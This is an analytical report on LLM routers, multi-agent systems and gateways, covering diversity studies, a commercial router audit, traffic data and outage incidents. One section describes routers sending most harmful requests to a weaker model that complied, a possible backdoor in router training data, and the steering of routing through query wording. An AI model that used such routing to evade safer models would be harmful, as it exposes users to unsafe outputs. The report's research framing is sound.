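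The router trained on long lists scored 14.8% on this task, well below the best single model. A developer who wants different users to get different answers therefore needs to train the router on single answers, and even then the gain may be small. Choosing a single model that varies its answers could matter more than using a router.

### What happens when models discuss their ideas

Models behind a router don't see each other's outputs, but in some systems, including the original mixture of agents, models receive each other's outputs as input before the final answer is produced. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied how this kind of exchange affects the variety of ideas.

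Their agents, usually in groups of three, discussed a research topic for several rounds and then produced one proposal with a title, a hypothesis and a method. For most settings, the researchers ran 50 separate sessions on each of 20 topics, which gave 1,000 proposals. They measured variety with the Vendi Score, the estimate of how many distinct texts a set contains. In the main experiment, every agent used DeepSeek-V3, but the roles differed:

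| Group | Vendi Score, all topics together | Average Vendi Score within a topic |
|---|---|---|
| Early-career researchers with equal status | 8.1 | 2.8 |
| Senior expert leading junior agents | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| Mix of senior, mid-career and junior researchers | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| No assigned roles | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.6 | 2.2 |

Groups of early-career researchers produced the most varied proposals on both measures. A panel of supposed experts from different fields had the lowest score across all topics, although a developer might expect it to have the most varied ideas. An AI judge rated the experts' proposals slightly higher for quality (8.5 out of 10, compared with 7.9) but found the early-career groups' proposals easier to carry out.

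Chen and colleagues argue that authority makes agents agree too quickly, and their transcripts partly support this. In about 61% of the sessions with a leader, junior agents opened their turns with deferential phrases such as "Building on...", while in fewer than 1% of sessions they opened with disagreement. In one session, the leader assigned the other two agents to discuss brain imaging and its limits. Neither suggested another direction, and the final proposal combined the leader's themes.

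Chen and colleagues describe groups with a leader as collapsing almost as badly as the expert panels, but these groups came second of the five when all topics were counted together. Seniority alone can't explain the results. In a separate test where all agents spoke in turn and saw the whole conversation, groups of senior researchers scored 3.1 within topics, compared with 2.2 for groups of first-year PhD students. Chen and colleagues therefore blame the combination of expertise and hierarchy.

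Adding agents helped only a little. Increasing the group from three to seven raised the average score within a topic from 3.09 to 3.32.

The researchers also tried having the agents write down their ideas before seeing anyone else's, a method that human groups use to avoid copying. This made the early discussion more varied, and the paper recommends it. But in a controlled test with senior researchers, writing separately first lowered the variety score of the final proposals from 3.1 to 2.7, and the score fell on all 20 topics. With PhD students, it made almost no difference. Varied first drafts therefore don't guarantee varied final answers. This is a concern for a mixture of agents, which also starts with separate drafts.

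### Groups of different models

All the agents in those groups used the same model, so they may have agreed partly because they had the same habits. Chen and colleagues therefore also formed groups from three models, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They ran two experiments of different sizes and compared the mixed groups with DeepSeek-V3 groups on the average score within a topic:

| Group | Proposals from mixed groups | DeepSeek-V3 only | Three different models |
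|---|---|---|---|
| Experts from different fields | 125 (5 topics) | 2.20 | 2.94 |
| Leader and junior agents | 125 (5 topics) | 2.29 | 2.62 |
| Early-career researchers, small test | 125 (5 topics) | 2.76 | 2.64 |
| Early-career researchers, large test | 1,000 (20 topics) | 2.75 | 3.40 |

In the small test, only the increase for the experts was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues conclude that mixing models helps when a hierarchy suppresses variety but adds nothing to groups of early-career researchers.

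Their larger test contradicts the second part of that conclusion. Mixing models raised the early-career groups' score by about 24%, and the score rose on 19 of the 20 topics. This result deserves more weight because both kinds of group covered the same topics with the same number of sessions. The small test compared mixed groups on five topics with DeepSeek-V3 groups on twenty, and it had only half as many sessions per topic. Since the Vendi Score tends to rise with the number of texts, this could have hidden a benefit from mixing.

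The larger test is good evidence that these mixed groups produced more varied ideas than DeepSeek-V3 alone. It doesn't show that mixing models was responsible, because GPT-4o or Claude might have produced equally varied proposals without the others. Comparing the mixed groups with groups that each use only one of the models would settle this. The experiments also cover only research proposals, and more varied proposals don't necessarily contain better ideas.

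### Whether merging narrows the range

At the end of each session, the group turned its discussion into a single proposal, sometimes written by an agent acting as editor. This step resembles what an aggregator does in a mixture of agents. But Chen and colleagues didn't test it separately, so their results don't show whether variety disappeared during the discussion or in this final step.

In principle, an aggregator could either narrow or widen the range of answers. Suppose six models each write a draft independently, and each draft has an 80% chance of comparing time to a river. At least four of the six drafts will then use the river comparison about 90% of the time. An aggregator that follows the majority would therefore give that comparison to at least 90% of users, compared with 80% if each user got one draft at random.

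However, at least one of the six drafts will contain a metaphor other than the river about 74% of the time. An aggregator that looked for the least common idea could therefore use the river for only 26% of users. The original merging prompt contains no instruction to do this, and its warning about biased or incorrect drafts might make an aggregator less likely to use an unusual draft.

A direct test would put the same open-ended question to a mixture of agents many times, then compare the variety of the final answers with that of the drafts. It would also need answers that the aggregator wrote without seeing any drafts, because the aggregator might produce a narrow range of answers even on its own.

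## Audit and traffic data from commercial routers

Most of the evidence so far comes from systems that researchers built for experiments. Companies that sell routers rarely publish how they divide their traffic, so outsiders have to test the products. The most thorough test is *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, an audit of six commercial routers by Wang and colleagues (not the group that introduced the mixture of agents). OpenRouter's public usage statistics give a partial view of which models developers use.

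### Six routers against a random choice

The auditors, Wang and colleagues, all work for Fastino Labs, which could gain from criticism of other routers. Fastino fine-tunes open models for customers and runs them, according to Ship or Skip's product comparison *Pioneer vs Vercel AI Gateway*, and some customers could buy that service instead of a router. The auditors also built their own router for the audit, but they report that it was no more accurate than a random choice either.

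The researchers tested the routers of OpenRouter, Microsoft Azure, Not Diamond, Nadir and Orca, plus the open-source vLLM Semantic Router. Some routers have several settings, such as a cost mode and a quality mode, for a total of 14. In late August 2026, the researchers sent each setting the same 800 benchmark queries, 100 from each of eight categories that ranged from coding to office work. They recorded which model the router chose, then ran that model themselves and graded its answer, so prices and model settings were the same for all the routers.

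The random baseline chooses between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, with odds set so that its average cost matches the router's. Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus and cost 96% less.

| Router | Settings tested | Models chosen per setting | Points below the random baseline | How far the source predicts the model (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | 6 | 6–10 | 2.0–8.8 | 0.49–0.60 |
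| Azure | 2 | 10–13 | 2.2–8.4 | 0.36–0.37 |
| Not Diamond | 2 | 5 | 4.1–8.8 | 0.60–0.68 |
| vLLM Semantic Router | 1 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.79 |
| Nadir | 2 | 2–3 | 1.4–1.8 | 0.39–0.45 |
| Orca | 1 | 96 | 10.5 | about 0 |

No setting beat the baseline. Only vLLM's came within the margin of error, and it had the advantage of training data that the researchers had supplied from the same benchmarks.

The baseline had advantages too. A random choice between two models works well only if both are good, and Wang and colleagues picked theirs after grading 26. Flash was also less than two weeks old, and some routers didn't offer it yet. The researchers also compared those routers with a random choice between two GPT-5.6 models. With this adjustment, five of the 14 settings were within the margin of error of the baseline, but none was clearly better than it.

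OpenRouter's own tests of the router it launched in August couldn't have revealed this, because they compared it only with the company's previous router.

The random baseline achieves its accuracy with very little variety in models. Judging from the range of costs in the audit, Flash cost about $6 per thousand queries and Opus about $139. Azure's balanced setting cost $15.69 per thousand, used 13 models and got 72.8% of queries right. At the same cost, the random baseline gets about 81% right but sends roughly 93% of queries to Flash, so its effective number of models is about 1.2.

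The effective numbers of the commercial routers are harder to calculate, because the audit shows each router's traffic shares only as shaded grids. A router's effective number can't exceed the number of models it chose. For example, the router Not Diamond had 132 models to choose from, but its effective number was at most 5.

The appendix gives exact counts for some models, totaled over all 14 settings. GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort answered 1,746 of about 11,200 queries, or 16%. Each setting had only 800 queries, so at least three settings used it. But the appendix omits the counts for the 26 fully graded models, which received more than half of the queries. Depending on how those queries were divided, the effective number of models across all settings could be from about 3 to 22.

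### One subject, one model

Most of the routers sent nearly all the queries from a given benchmark to one model. Wang and colleagues call this "semantic matching" and measure it with adjusted mutual information, shown in the table's last column. A score of 0 means knowing which benchmark a query came from doesn't help predict the router's choice, and 1 means the benchmark completely determines the choice.

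Some matching is reasonable because some benchmarks are harder and need a stronger model. A router with perfect information about each query's difficulty, choosing between Flash and Opus, scored 0.19 to 0.31. But the commercial routers other than Orca scored higher, and within a single benchmark most of them showed no clear tendency to send harder queries to stronger models.

Some routers rely on broad categories by design. The version of OpenRouter's router in the audit chose models by type of task. vLLM's router had the highest score partly because the researchers gave it the benchmark's own eight categories. An earlier study, *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025), also found that routers often rely on broad categories.

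This kind of concentration doesn't show up in overall traffic shares. Suppose a router handles eight equally common subjects and sends each to a different model. Its effective number of models is 8 overall, the highest possible, but only 1 within each subject. To check whether a router protects people from shared errors, an auditor would need to calculate the effective number for each subject.

Routers may match models to subjects less closely than the audit suggests. Queries from one benchmark often share a format, such as a list of lettered options, and a router may respond to that format rather than to the subject. Real questions about medicine vary more in format, so a router might spread them over more models.

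### The router that used 96 models

Orca spread the queries from each benchmark over dozens of models, so its choice of model barely depended on which benchmark a query came from. It was also the least accurate router in the audit, getting 71.0% of queries right.

Orca's effective number of models was probably several dozen. The appendix lists more than 70 models that received 40 queries or fewer across all 14 settings, some of them very old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Orca probably chose most of these, since no other setting used more than 13 models. With an effective number of 50, two pharmacies that drew their models independently would get the same one only 2% of the time, so a patient could get a second opinion from a different model, though often a weak one.

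Orca may not always behave like this. Its adaptive mode learns from the traffic it receives, so it has to try many models to identify the good ones. The researchers sent it 1,000 warm-up queries, but with 187 models to choose from, that is about five per model. Much of the variety could be experimentation that would fade as the router learned. A customer with little traffic might stay in this phase for a long time.

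### Why the hardest queries don't go to the strongest models

A router that could detect difficulty would presumably reserve its strongest models for the hardest queries. Wang and colleagues define a query's difficulty as the share of the 26 models that fail on it. They compute a measure, γ, over all pairs of queries that differ in both difficulty and the strength of the chosen model. It is the share of these pairs where the harder query got the stronger model, minus the share where it got the weaker one.

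The highest value for any commercial setting was 0.18, which means the harder query went to the stronger model 59% of the time and to the weaker one 41%. The researchers call this "difficulty blindness".

They argue that routers have little reason to do better, because developers judge them by correct answers per dollar. Suppose the chance that a model with ability θ answers a query of difficulty d correctly is

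σ(θ − d) = 1 / (1 + e^(d − θ)).

If a strong model has θ = 2 and a weak one has θ = 0, the strong model is right on 73% of medium-difficulty queries (d = 1) and the weak one on 27%, so using the strong model gains 46 points. On very hard queries (d = 5), they are right 5% and 1% of the time, and the gain is only 4 points. A router with a limited budget therefore gets more correct answers by sending medium queries to the strong model and the hardest ones to the weak model, where they will almost always be answered wrongly.

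The audit's data fit this explanation. The researchers paired Opus with a much weaker model, gpt-oss-20b, and sent one fifth of the queries to Opus. Accuracy was 6.3 points higher when they sent Opus the second-hardest fifth than when they sent it the hardest fifth.

The same incentive gives routers a reason to send queries with short answers to the expensive model, since those cost less to answer. With the same pair, sending Opus the fifth of queries with the shortest answers was only 1.6 points less accurate than sending it the hardest fifth, and cost 1.5% as much. In five of the commercial settings, queries that needed longer answers tended to go to cheaper models, although such queries are usually harder. The researchers call this "length reversal".

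Wang and colleagues propose scoring routers partly on how often they send hard queries to the strong model, even when that model would fail too. They admit this is a judgment about what users want. Scoring routers this way would change which model answers the hardest questions but wouldn't reward a router for using more models.

### Do models have different strengths?

The researchers call the fourth pattern in the audit "roster suboptimality", meaning that a router's pool leaves out some of the best-value models or includes models that aren't worth their price. Nadir, for example, offered only Claude models, and neither of its cheaper ones was among the best for its price.

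A large pool makes sense if the models in it are good at different things. To test this, Wang and colleagues compared two ways of predicting which models would answer which queries correctly. The simple version uses the formula above, with one ability score per model and one difficulty score per query. The richer version predicts that model i will answer query j correctly with probability

σ(θᵢ − dⱼ + pᵢ · fⱼ),

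where fⱼ is a list of up to eight features of the query and pᵢ describes how well the model does with each. If one model were unusually good at law and another at chemistry, the extra term could capture it.

The richer version was only slightly better. The typical probability that the formula gave to the actual outcome rose from about 76% to 79% (the average negative log-likelihood fell from 0.27 to 0.24). The test was also easier than real routing, because it estimated each query's features from how the other models had done on it, which a working router can't know in advance.

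If a single ability score describes the models well, the strongest model is the most likely to do well on every query. A router then has no reason to call a weaker model except to save money.

The models may still fail on different questions. Suppose a strong model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly and a weaker one has a 50% chance, independently. Both fail 20% of the time, so asking both yields at least one right answer 80% of the time. A router that can choose only one should still always choose the strong model, even though the weaker one offers a useful second opinion. Asking the strong model twice might provide some of the same benefit, but the researchers ran each model only once per query, so their data can't show how much of the benefit comes from using different models.

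The finding may not hold for every pool of models. On SPROUT, a benchmark with older and more varied models, choosing a model by source worked better than choosing by difficulty. Wang and colleagues also accept that differences in specialty could matter when a router chooses among several of the strongest models, or if developers start building more specialized models.

### Two models are nearly enough

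The researchers then asked how many models a router needs. They considered a hypothetical router that knew exactly how difficult each query was and always sent harder queries to stronger models. For each budget, it used the test results themselves to choose the best pool of models. The best pool of two was always within one percentage point of the accuracy of the best pool of any size. Small pools were also enough on four other sets of results, including RouterBench and SPROUT.

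The hypothetical router is given the difficulty of each query, but not which models will answer it correctly. An oracle with the latter information could gain much more from a large pool, as the benchmark experiments showed. The result therefore means that a router gets almost none of the benefit of variety if it can only rank queries by difficulty, but it doesn't rule out a benefit for routers with more information.

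When the two models are well chosen, routing between them adds little. Fastino's own router predicts each query's difficulty and sends the harder ones to Opus, but its accuracy was no different from that of random choice at any budget. On the hardest quarter of the queries, Opus led Flash by 7.2 points, but the margin of error was 7.6 points.

Developers who care only about accuracy and cost therefore have little reason to keep a varied pool. They could keep only two models and lose at most about a point. Wang and colleagues treat every extra model as a risk, because it gives the router another way to choose badly. A developer who wants second opinions, a wider range of essays or a backup during an outage would have to weigh those benefits separately from accuracy and cost.

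### How far the audit applies to real use

All the queries were in English and came from benchmarks, which may not resemble what people ask. Models can differ more in other languages, so a larger pool of them might be more useful to a company with customers in many countries.

Each query was also a single message. In a longer conversation, changing models costs extra because the new model must reprocess the earlier text. OpenRouter's router is therefore designed to keep a conversation on one model as long as it remains a leading choice for the task, which makes users less likely to see answers from several models. The audit left out routers for coding agents, such as Cursor's and Factory's, because they choose a model at each step of a session.

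The researchers also sent the routers only the text of each query, without the tool descriptions that a customer might include. This omission could have affected the results for the tool-use category.

These products also change quickly. OpenRouter now says its automatic router adjusts how much reasoning a model does and switches models when an agent gets stuck, so the audit's scores for OpenRouter may not apply to the current version. The other routers' scores may also soon be out of date. A change to one company's router doesn't affect the results on specialization and pool size, because those results depend on the models.

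### What OpenRouter's customers use

OpenRouter is one of the few companies to publish traffic figures. According to Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026), OpenRouter had 8 million users and 400 models in May, and the payments company Stripe agreed in August to buy it for more than $8 billion.

OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) counts the tokens (word fragments) that each model reads and writes. These were the ten most used models in the ranking with data through September 15, 2026:

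| Model | Developer | Tokens (trillions) | Share of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 17.4 | 21% |
| Hy4 preview | Tencent | 13.6 | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | DeepSeek | 11.5 | 14% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Z.ai | 11.4 | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 8.0 | 10% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 8.0 | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0423 | DeepSeek | 4.3 | 5% |
| Hy3 | Tencent | 4.3 | 5% |
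| Nemotron 3 Ultra (free) | Nvidia | 3.4 | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 2.4 | 3% |

The effective number of models among these ten is 7.6. It must be higher for the whole platform, because hundreds of less-used models share the remaining traffic. But three of the ten are versions of DeepSeek's Flash model, and models from one developer often make similar errors. Counting developers instead of models gives an effective number of 5.1.

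The leading models also change often. On August 25, Axios reported that the five most popular models on OpenRouter were all open models, which anyone can download and run. Three weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was first. Tunguz, an investor who follows the market, says that even among open models, the lead has passed between several companies since late 2025. A flaw in one popular model might therefore affect many users for only a few months, unless its successors share it.

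Token share can be a misleading measure of which companies customers depend on. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) notes that premium developers' tokens cost 10 to 30 times as much as other developers' tokens. A developer with 10% of the tokens, at ten times everyone else's price, would receive 53% of the spending. Anthropic had no model in the top ten by tokens, but it could still account for a large share of spending.

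Developers' choices also differ by task. According to Tunguz (2025), 80% of DeepSeek's traffic on OpenRouter in November 2025 was roleplay, while 60% of Anthropic's was programming. These are shares of each company's own traffic, so they don't show what share of all programming traffic went to Anthropic, which is needed to measure concentration within programming.

OpenRouter also handles only part of the market. *State of AI*, a study of the platform's traffic by the venture capital firm a16z, reports that OpenRouter processed just over a trillion tokens a day in late 2025. OpenAI's service for developers averaged about 8.6 trillion. People who use a platform with hundreds of models may be unusually willing to switch between models, so the market as a whole could be more concentrated than OpenRouter's traffic.

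### Who chose the model?

The ranking doesn't separate requests where a developer named a model from those where OpenRouter's automatic router chose one. The table's figures therefore can't show whether the router uses a wider or narrower range of models than developers do.

In August, the two kinds of choice were closely connected, because the router based its choices on which models customers had spent money on in the past week. In its announcement, OpenRouter doesn't say whether that spending included the router's own traffic. If it did, a model that the router chose often would have looked more popular and received still more traffic.

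Before that, OpenRouter's automatic router ran on Not Diamond's technology, according to OpenRouter's help pages. Two companies that bought routers from different vendors could therefore have been relying on the same system without knowing it.

LiteLLM reported that its automatic router cut spending by 51% over 272,876 live requests, compared with sending every request to the most expensive tier of models. Cheaper models handled 95% of the requests. The effective number of models was 1.1 if a single model handled all of that 95%, or 2.2 if two models shared it equally. Savings rose from 43% in the first full month to 61% in the last, as the operators adjusted which queries went to which tier.

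LiteLLM also used a language model to run a blind comparison of 143 of the router's responses with those of the model already in use, and 78% of the comparisons were ties. That supports using the cheaper models, but the test didn't measure whether the tied answers gave the same advice.

### One model on many hosts

Routers like OpenRouter's often also choose which company runs the model, a choice that has little to do with behavioral diversity. Several companies may host the same open model, and when a developer asks for that model, the router has to pick one of them. OpenRouter used to favor the cheapest host, but it now also weighs speed and reliability.

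Suppose a pharmacy always asks for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and OpenRouter spreads its questions over ten hosts. This gives the pharmacy some protection if one host fails, but if the model is wrong about warfarin, it will probably be wrong on all ten. The effective number of models is 1, even though the effective number of hosts may be 10. Claims that a router "uses many providers" are therefore ambiguous, because a provider can be a company that develops models or one that runs them.

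### Do customers of one router get the same errors?

No public data directly shows whether commercial routers keep AI behavior diverse. OpenRouter releases daily totals for the 50 most used models and doesn't sell customers' prompts. The totals don't show whether two customers asked the same question, which model each of them got, or whether the answers were right.

The audit comes closer, because it includes graded answers from 14 settings to the same 800 queries. One of OpenRouter's settings got 22.1% of the queries wrong, and Azure's quality setting got 20.7% wrong. Both would be wrong on 4.6% of queries if their errors were independent, and on 20.7% if their errors overlapped as much as possible. Wang and colleagues could calculate the actual figure from their data but don't report it.

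That figure would describe customers of different routers. For customers of the same router, an auditor would also need to know how consistently the router chooses, which the audit could not measure because it sent each query to each setting only once. A better test would send the same questions from several accounts, with different standing instructions and on different days, and record which model answered each time and whether the answer was right.

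The results would then need to be compared with what customers would do without the router. If developers chose models independently, in proportion to the token shares in the table, two of them would pick the same model about 13% of the time. With a router that assigns one model to each subject, two customers would get the same model for a warfarin question nearly every time. But token shares are a poor guide to how many customers use each model, and developers of medical products may already favor the same few. If most of them had picked GPT-5.6 Luna anyway, the router would add little to the errors they share.

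## Incidents and failures in shared routers and gateways

Two pharmacies that use different AI models can still fail together if they reach those models through the same router or gateway. A gateway forwards requests to several providers, enforces each customer's usage limits and tries a substitute when a provider fails. Some products combine a router and a gateway.

The evidence on these failures consists of one well-known incident, a few bug reports and several laboratory tests. It shows how such failures can happen but not how often, because none of it includes a failure rate for gateways in normal use.

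### The day ChatGPT's switcher broke

Before August 2025, ChatGPT users picked a model from a menu. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the menu a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). GPT-5 replaced it with what OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* call a "single auto-switching system", in which a router decided whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model would answer. Paying users could also choose the reasoning model themselves.

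GPT-5's router failed on August 7, during the launch. Altman wrote the next day that the "autoswitcher" had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025, and in Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, 2025). He also announced changes to the "decision boundary", which affects when the router switches models.

He didn't explain what caused the fault, how many people it affected or which model had answered them. Most likely, the fast model answered hard questions meant for the reasoning model. Suppose the reasoning model gets 10% of hard questions wrong and the fast one 40%. Everyone who relied on the switcher would then have received four times as many wrong answers to hard questions on the same day, although neither model had changed.

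The backlash that followed is a poor measure of the damage because users had other complaints. Goldman reports that many were upset about losing older models, which some had treated as friends or therapists. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, told her that people were disappointed because GPT-5 wasn't a big improvement. OpenAI also had a reason to blame a temporary fault rather than the models.

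This router chose only among OpenAI's models, so the incident doesn't show a router erasing differences between companies. ChatGPT users could avoid the fault by using another company's chatbot. If many companies used a router with a similar fault, someone who changed apps might still reach the same router.

### From automatic switching to thinking levels

Altman promised to show users which model was answering and to make it easier to request the reasoning model. OpenAI also kept GPT-4o, an older model, available to paying users.

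OpenAI then used the router for safety, sending messages from people in acute distress to reasoning models. In October 2025, it decided that its updated fast model, GPT-5 Instant, handled these messages just as well, and began sending them to that model instead, even when users had selected a different non-reasoning model. So a single rule change could move one kind of conversation to a different model for a very large number of people.

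On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its Free and Go plans to a reasoning model, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported. GPT-5.2 Instant became their default. These users no longer depended on the switcher, but one model now answered both their easy and hard questions unless they chose another.

Paying users kept the feature longer. In March 2026, OpenAI moved it to a "Configure" menu under the name "Auto-switch to Thinking", according to a notice reposted in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). The setting stayed on for people whose last chat had used automatic switching.

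GPT-6 arrived in ChatGPT in October 2026. By the end of the month, most paying users chose how long the model should think, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. GPT-6 Sol handles every level except Pro, which uses GPT-6 Astra. Business customers have a setting that adds thinking automatically, but Plus and Pro subscribers don't have it on the web. If that setting failed, GPT-6 Sol would probably still answer but think for a different length of time.

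ChatGPT still switches some users to another model when they reach their limits. On the $200 Pro plan, for example, it switches from GPT-6 Pro to a GPT-5.6 model once a subscriber uses up the weekly allowance.

### When a router judges the category instead of the query

Changing a threshold like OpenAI's decision boundary can affect an entire category of queries at once. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* tested three openly available routers trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Each router chose between GPT-4o and a much weaker model, such as Mistral 7B. One change in the threshold cut the share of mathematics questions sent to GPT-4o from 100% to 0%.

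The researchers also tested two of Amazon's commercial routers. One chose between two Llama models and the other between two Claude models. The table shows how often each router picked the stronger model:

| Router | Simple programming | Simple arithmetic | Writing | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open router (matrix factorization) | 100% | 100% | 20% | 4% |
| Open router (small text classifier) | 100% | 98% | 45% | 8% |
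| Open router (language model) | 92% | 100% | 55% | 48% |
| Amazon, Llama models | 32% | 70% | 75% | 69% |
| Amazon, Claude models | 30% | 64% | 70% | 10% |

The open routers sent even questions like "Calculate 15 − 62" to GPT-4o, which wastes money but doesn't harm the user. Amazon's routers did this less often but still sent most simple arithmetic to the stronger model.

A safe model in the pool gives little protection if the router rarely sends it harmful requests. In the test, Mistral 7B complied with every harmful request, while GPT-4o refused all the plainly worded ones. The first router in the table sent 96% of these requests to the weaker model. If that model were Mistral, the service would comply with about 96% of them, compared with 50% if it chose between the two models at random.

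The training data may explain this. Of the 48 harmful requests that went to the weaker model, 45 closely resembled examples in the data. The researchers suggest this could be a "backdoor attack", but the resemblance doesn't show that anyone tampered with the data. People may simply have preferred a helpful answer to a refusal.

The danger depends on how often the weaker model complies with harmful requests. Amazon's Claude router also sent 90% of harmful requests to its weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, but the study reports compliance only for Mistral and GPT-4o, so Haiku may have refused many of them.

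A shared router would repeat such mistakes in every application that uses the same settings and models. People can also manipulate a router's choice of model through the wording of a query.

### How one customer's errors can affect another

A gateway can also change which model a customer gets for reasons unrelated to the query. When a model's host returns errors, the gateway may stop using that host for a short cooldown period. Customers often share the record of these cooldowns, so that after one customer's request fails, others can avoid the same failure.

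Putting a host on cooldown for all customers after one customer's request fails works well if the host is down for everyone. But that customer may have caused the error by exceeding a limit, or the host may recover before the cooldown ends. In either case, the gateway withholds a working model from other customers.

*Cooldown Landmines* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one customer's rate-limit errors affect another customer's requests on LiteLLM's gateway. One customer's traffic triggered rate-limit errors at two simulated hosts. After both hosts had recovered, another customer sent 12 requests in each of five runs. The standard gateway sent 54 of these 60 requests to a fallback. When the gateway kept a separate record of each customer's rate-limit errors, it sent none to the fallback.

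An unnecessary fallback can be worse than a short delay. The substitute may behave differently or run in a region where the customer doesn't allow its data. If the customer forbids such substitutes, the request gets no answer.

The same problem can distort a vote between models. Gao and colleagues had a panel of five voters answer nine multiple-choice questions. Four voters used a DeepSeek model, and the fifth always gave the same answer. When the gateway withheld the model from the four, the fifth voter's answer replaced the panel's on eight questions, and all five decisions that had been right became wrong. Requiring at least three votes prevented these wrong decisions but left all nine questions undecided. A mixture of agents could lose most of its drafts in the same way before they reach the aggregator.

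Separate records lead to more requests, because each customer has to discover a shared limit for itself. When 64 customers hit limits at the same time, the hosts received a median of 209 requests instead of 15. The modified gateway also did worse in one test of server faults, even though it still shared records of those faults. Soon after the hosts recovered, it served 13 of 40 requests, while the standard version served 35. Gao and colleagues do not explain this difference.

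These results probably apply to other gateways that share failure records, but the effect may differ in size. LiteLLM's default cooldown lasts five seconds, while several of the tests used 12 to 20 seconds. The researchers found a similar problem in another gateway, Kong, but only when they turned on a feature that is off by default. All the tests used the researchers' own equipment and artificial traffic, so they don't show how often real customers lose access this way.

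### When everyone falls back on the same substitute

Fallback rules can also concentrate traffic when the original provider really has failed. Suppose a hundred pharmacies use five models, twenty on each, and one model's provider goes down. If its twenty pharmacies spread evenly over the other four models, each model gets 25% more traffic and the effective number of models is 4. If all twenty switch to the same model, that model's traffic doubles and the effective number is 3.6.

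The loss of variety is small at first, but the extra traffic may overload the substitute. If the substitute also fails and its forty pharmacies all move to the same third model, that model serves sixty of the hundred pharmacies and the effective number falls to 2.3.

In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) describe how a substitute model can be overwhelmed. They ran 100 conversations at once on an OpenAI model, simulated its failure and sent all the conversations to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their free account allowed only 15 requests a minute, so Gemini rejected most of the requests it received. The rejected requests were all resent together after the same delay, which kept using up the limit until the researchers' own system crashed.

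They recommend doubling the wait after each failure and adding a random delay, so that requests don't all return at once. But at 15 requests a minute, 100 requests take more than six minutes, and in their final setup each request gave up after five attempts, within little more than half a minute. Their final tests also replaced Gemini with a Claude model. Spreading requests out doesn't ensure that a substitute has enough capacity for everyone.

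A companion paper, *Failure Atlas* by Pandey and Singh (2026), describes a test in which 100 agents retried in step after a brief provider error, and a quarter of their requests failed permanently. The paper catalogs this and four other gateway failures, three of which come from public bug reports about LiteLLM. In one of these, the gateway sometimes kept counting a request as active after the provider failed to answer it. The count could eventually reach the customer's limit, and the gateway would then reject all of that customer's requests even though none were running.

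Pandey and Singh call a failure "loud" if it produces an error that ordinary monitoring can detect, and "silent" if the system still reports success. One of their silent failures merged a model's instructions for separate tools into a single garbled text. In the other, conversations became mixed up when 100 ran at once, and the share of answers that drew correctly on the earlier conversation fell to about 28%.

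The researchers argue that silent failures are more dangerous because monitoring misses them. This is plausible, but their evidence is thin. Only two of the five failures are silent, and the mixed-up conversations came from a mistake in the researchers' own test software. Both researchers work at Metriqual, which runs its own gateway.

### What a gateway protects against

Gateways exist partly because providers fail, and *ContinuityBench* also measures how well gateways handle those failures. In its main experiment, Pandey and Singh simulated 750 failures of an OpenAI model partway through a conversation. The gateway passed the whole conversation to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could answer the user's last question only by recalling something said earlier, such as a favorite cuisine. Claude answered correctly in 744 cases. In the other six, it left out a detail, such as the day in a date.

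The paper compares this with a gateway that passes on only the user's last message. That gateway succeeded in none of the 750 cases, but the result is weak evidence about existing products, because Claude couldn't have known the answer without the earlier conversation. According to the paper, LiteLLM forwards the identical request to the substitute, and requests in the format the paper describes normally contain the whole conversation.

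The 744 successes are better evidence because they show that a user can continue a conversation with another company's model after the first one fails, at least when the substitute is working and has enough capacity. But the conversations were artificial, and the questions tested only simple recall.

Customers who share a gateway can thus have fewer outages each but more outages at the same time. Suppose two pharmacies use different providers, each of which is down 1% of the time, independently of the other. They then join a gateway that lets each use the other's provider as a substitute, but the gateway itself is down 0.1% of the time:

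| | Without the gateway | With the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Each pharmacy's downtime per year | 88 hours | 9.6 hours |
| Time when both are down | 0.9 hours | 9.6 hours |

(These figures are invented and assume that a working provider can always handle both pharmacies.)

The gateway greatly improves each pharmacy's service, unlike the shared router in the earlier two-firm case, which left each firm's error rate unchanged. But a patient who needs at least one pharmacy to answer is worse off. A pharmacy could keep most of the benefit and avoid many of the shared outages by arranging a direct connection to one provider for when the gateway is down.
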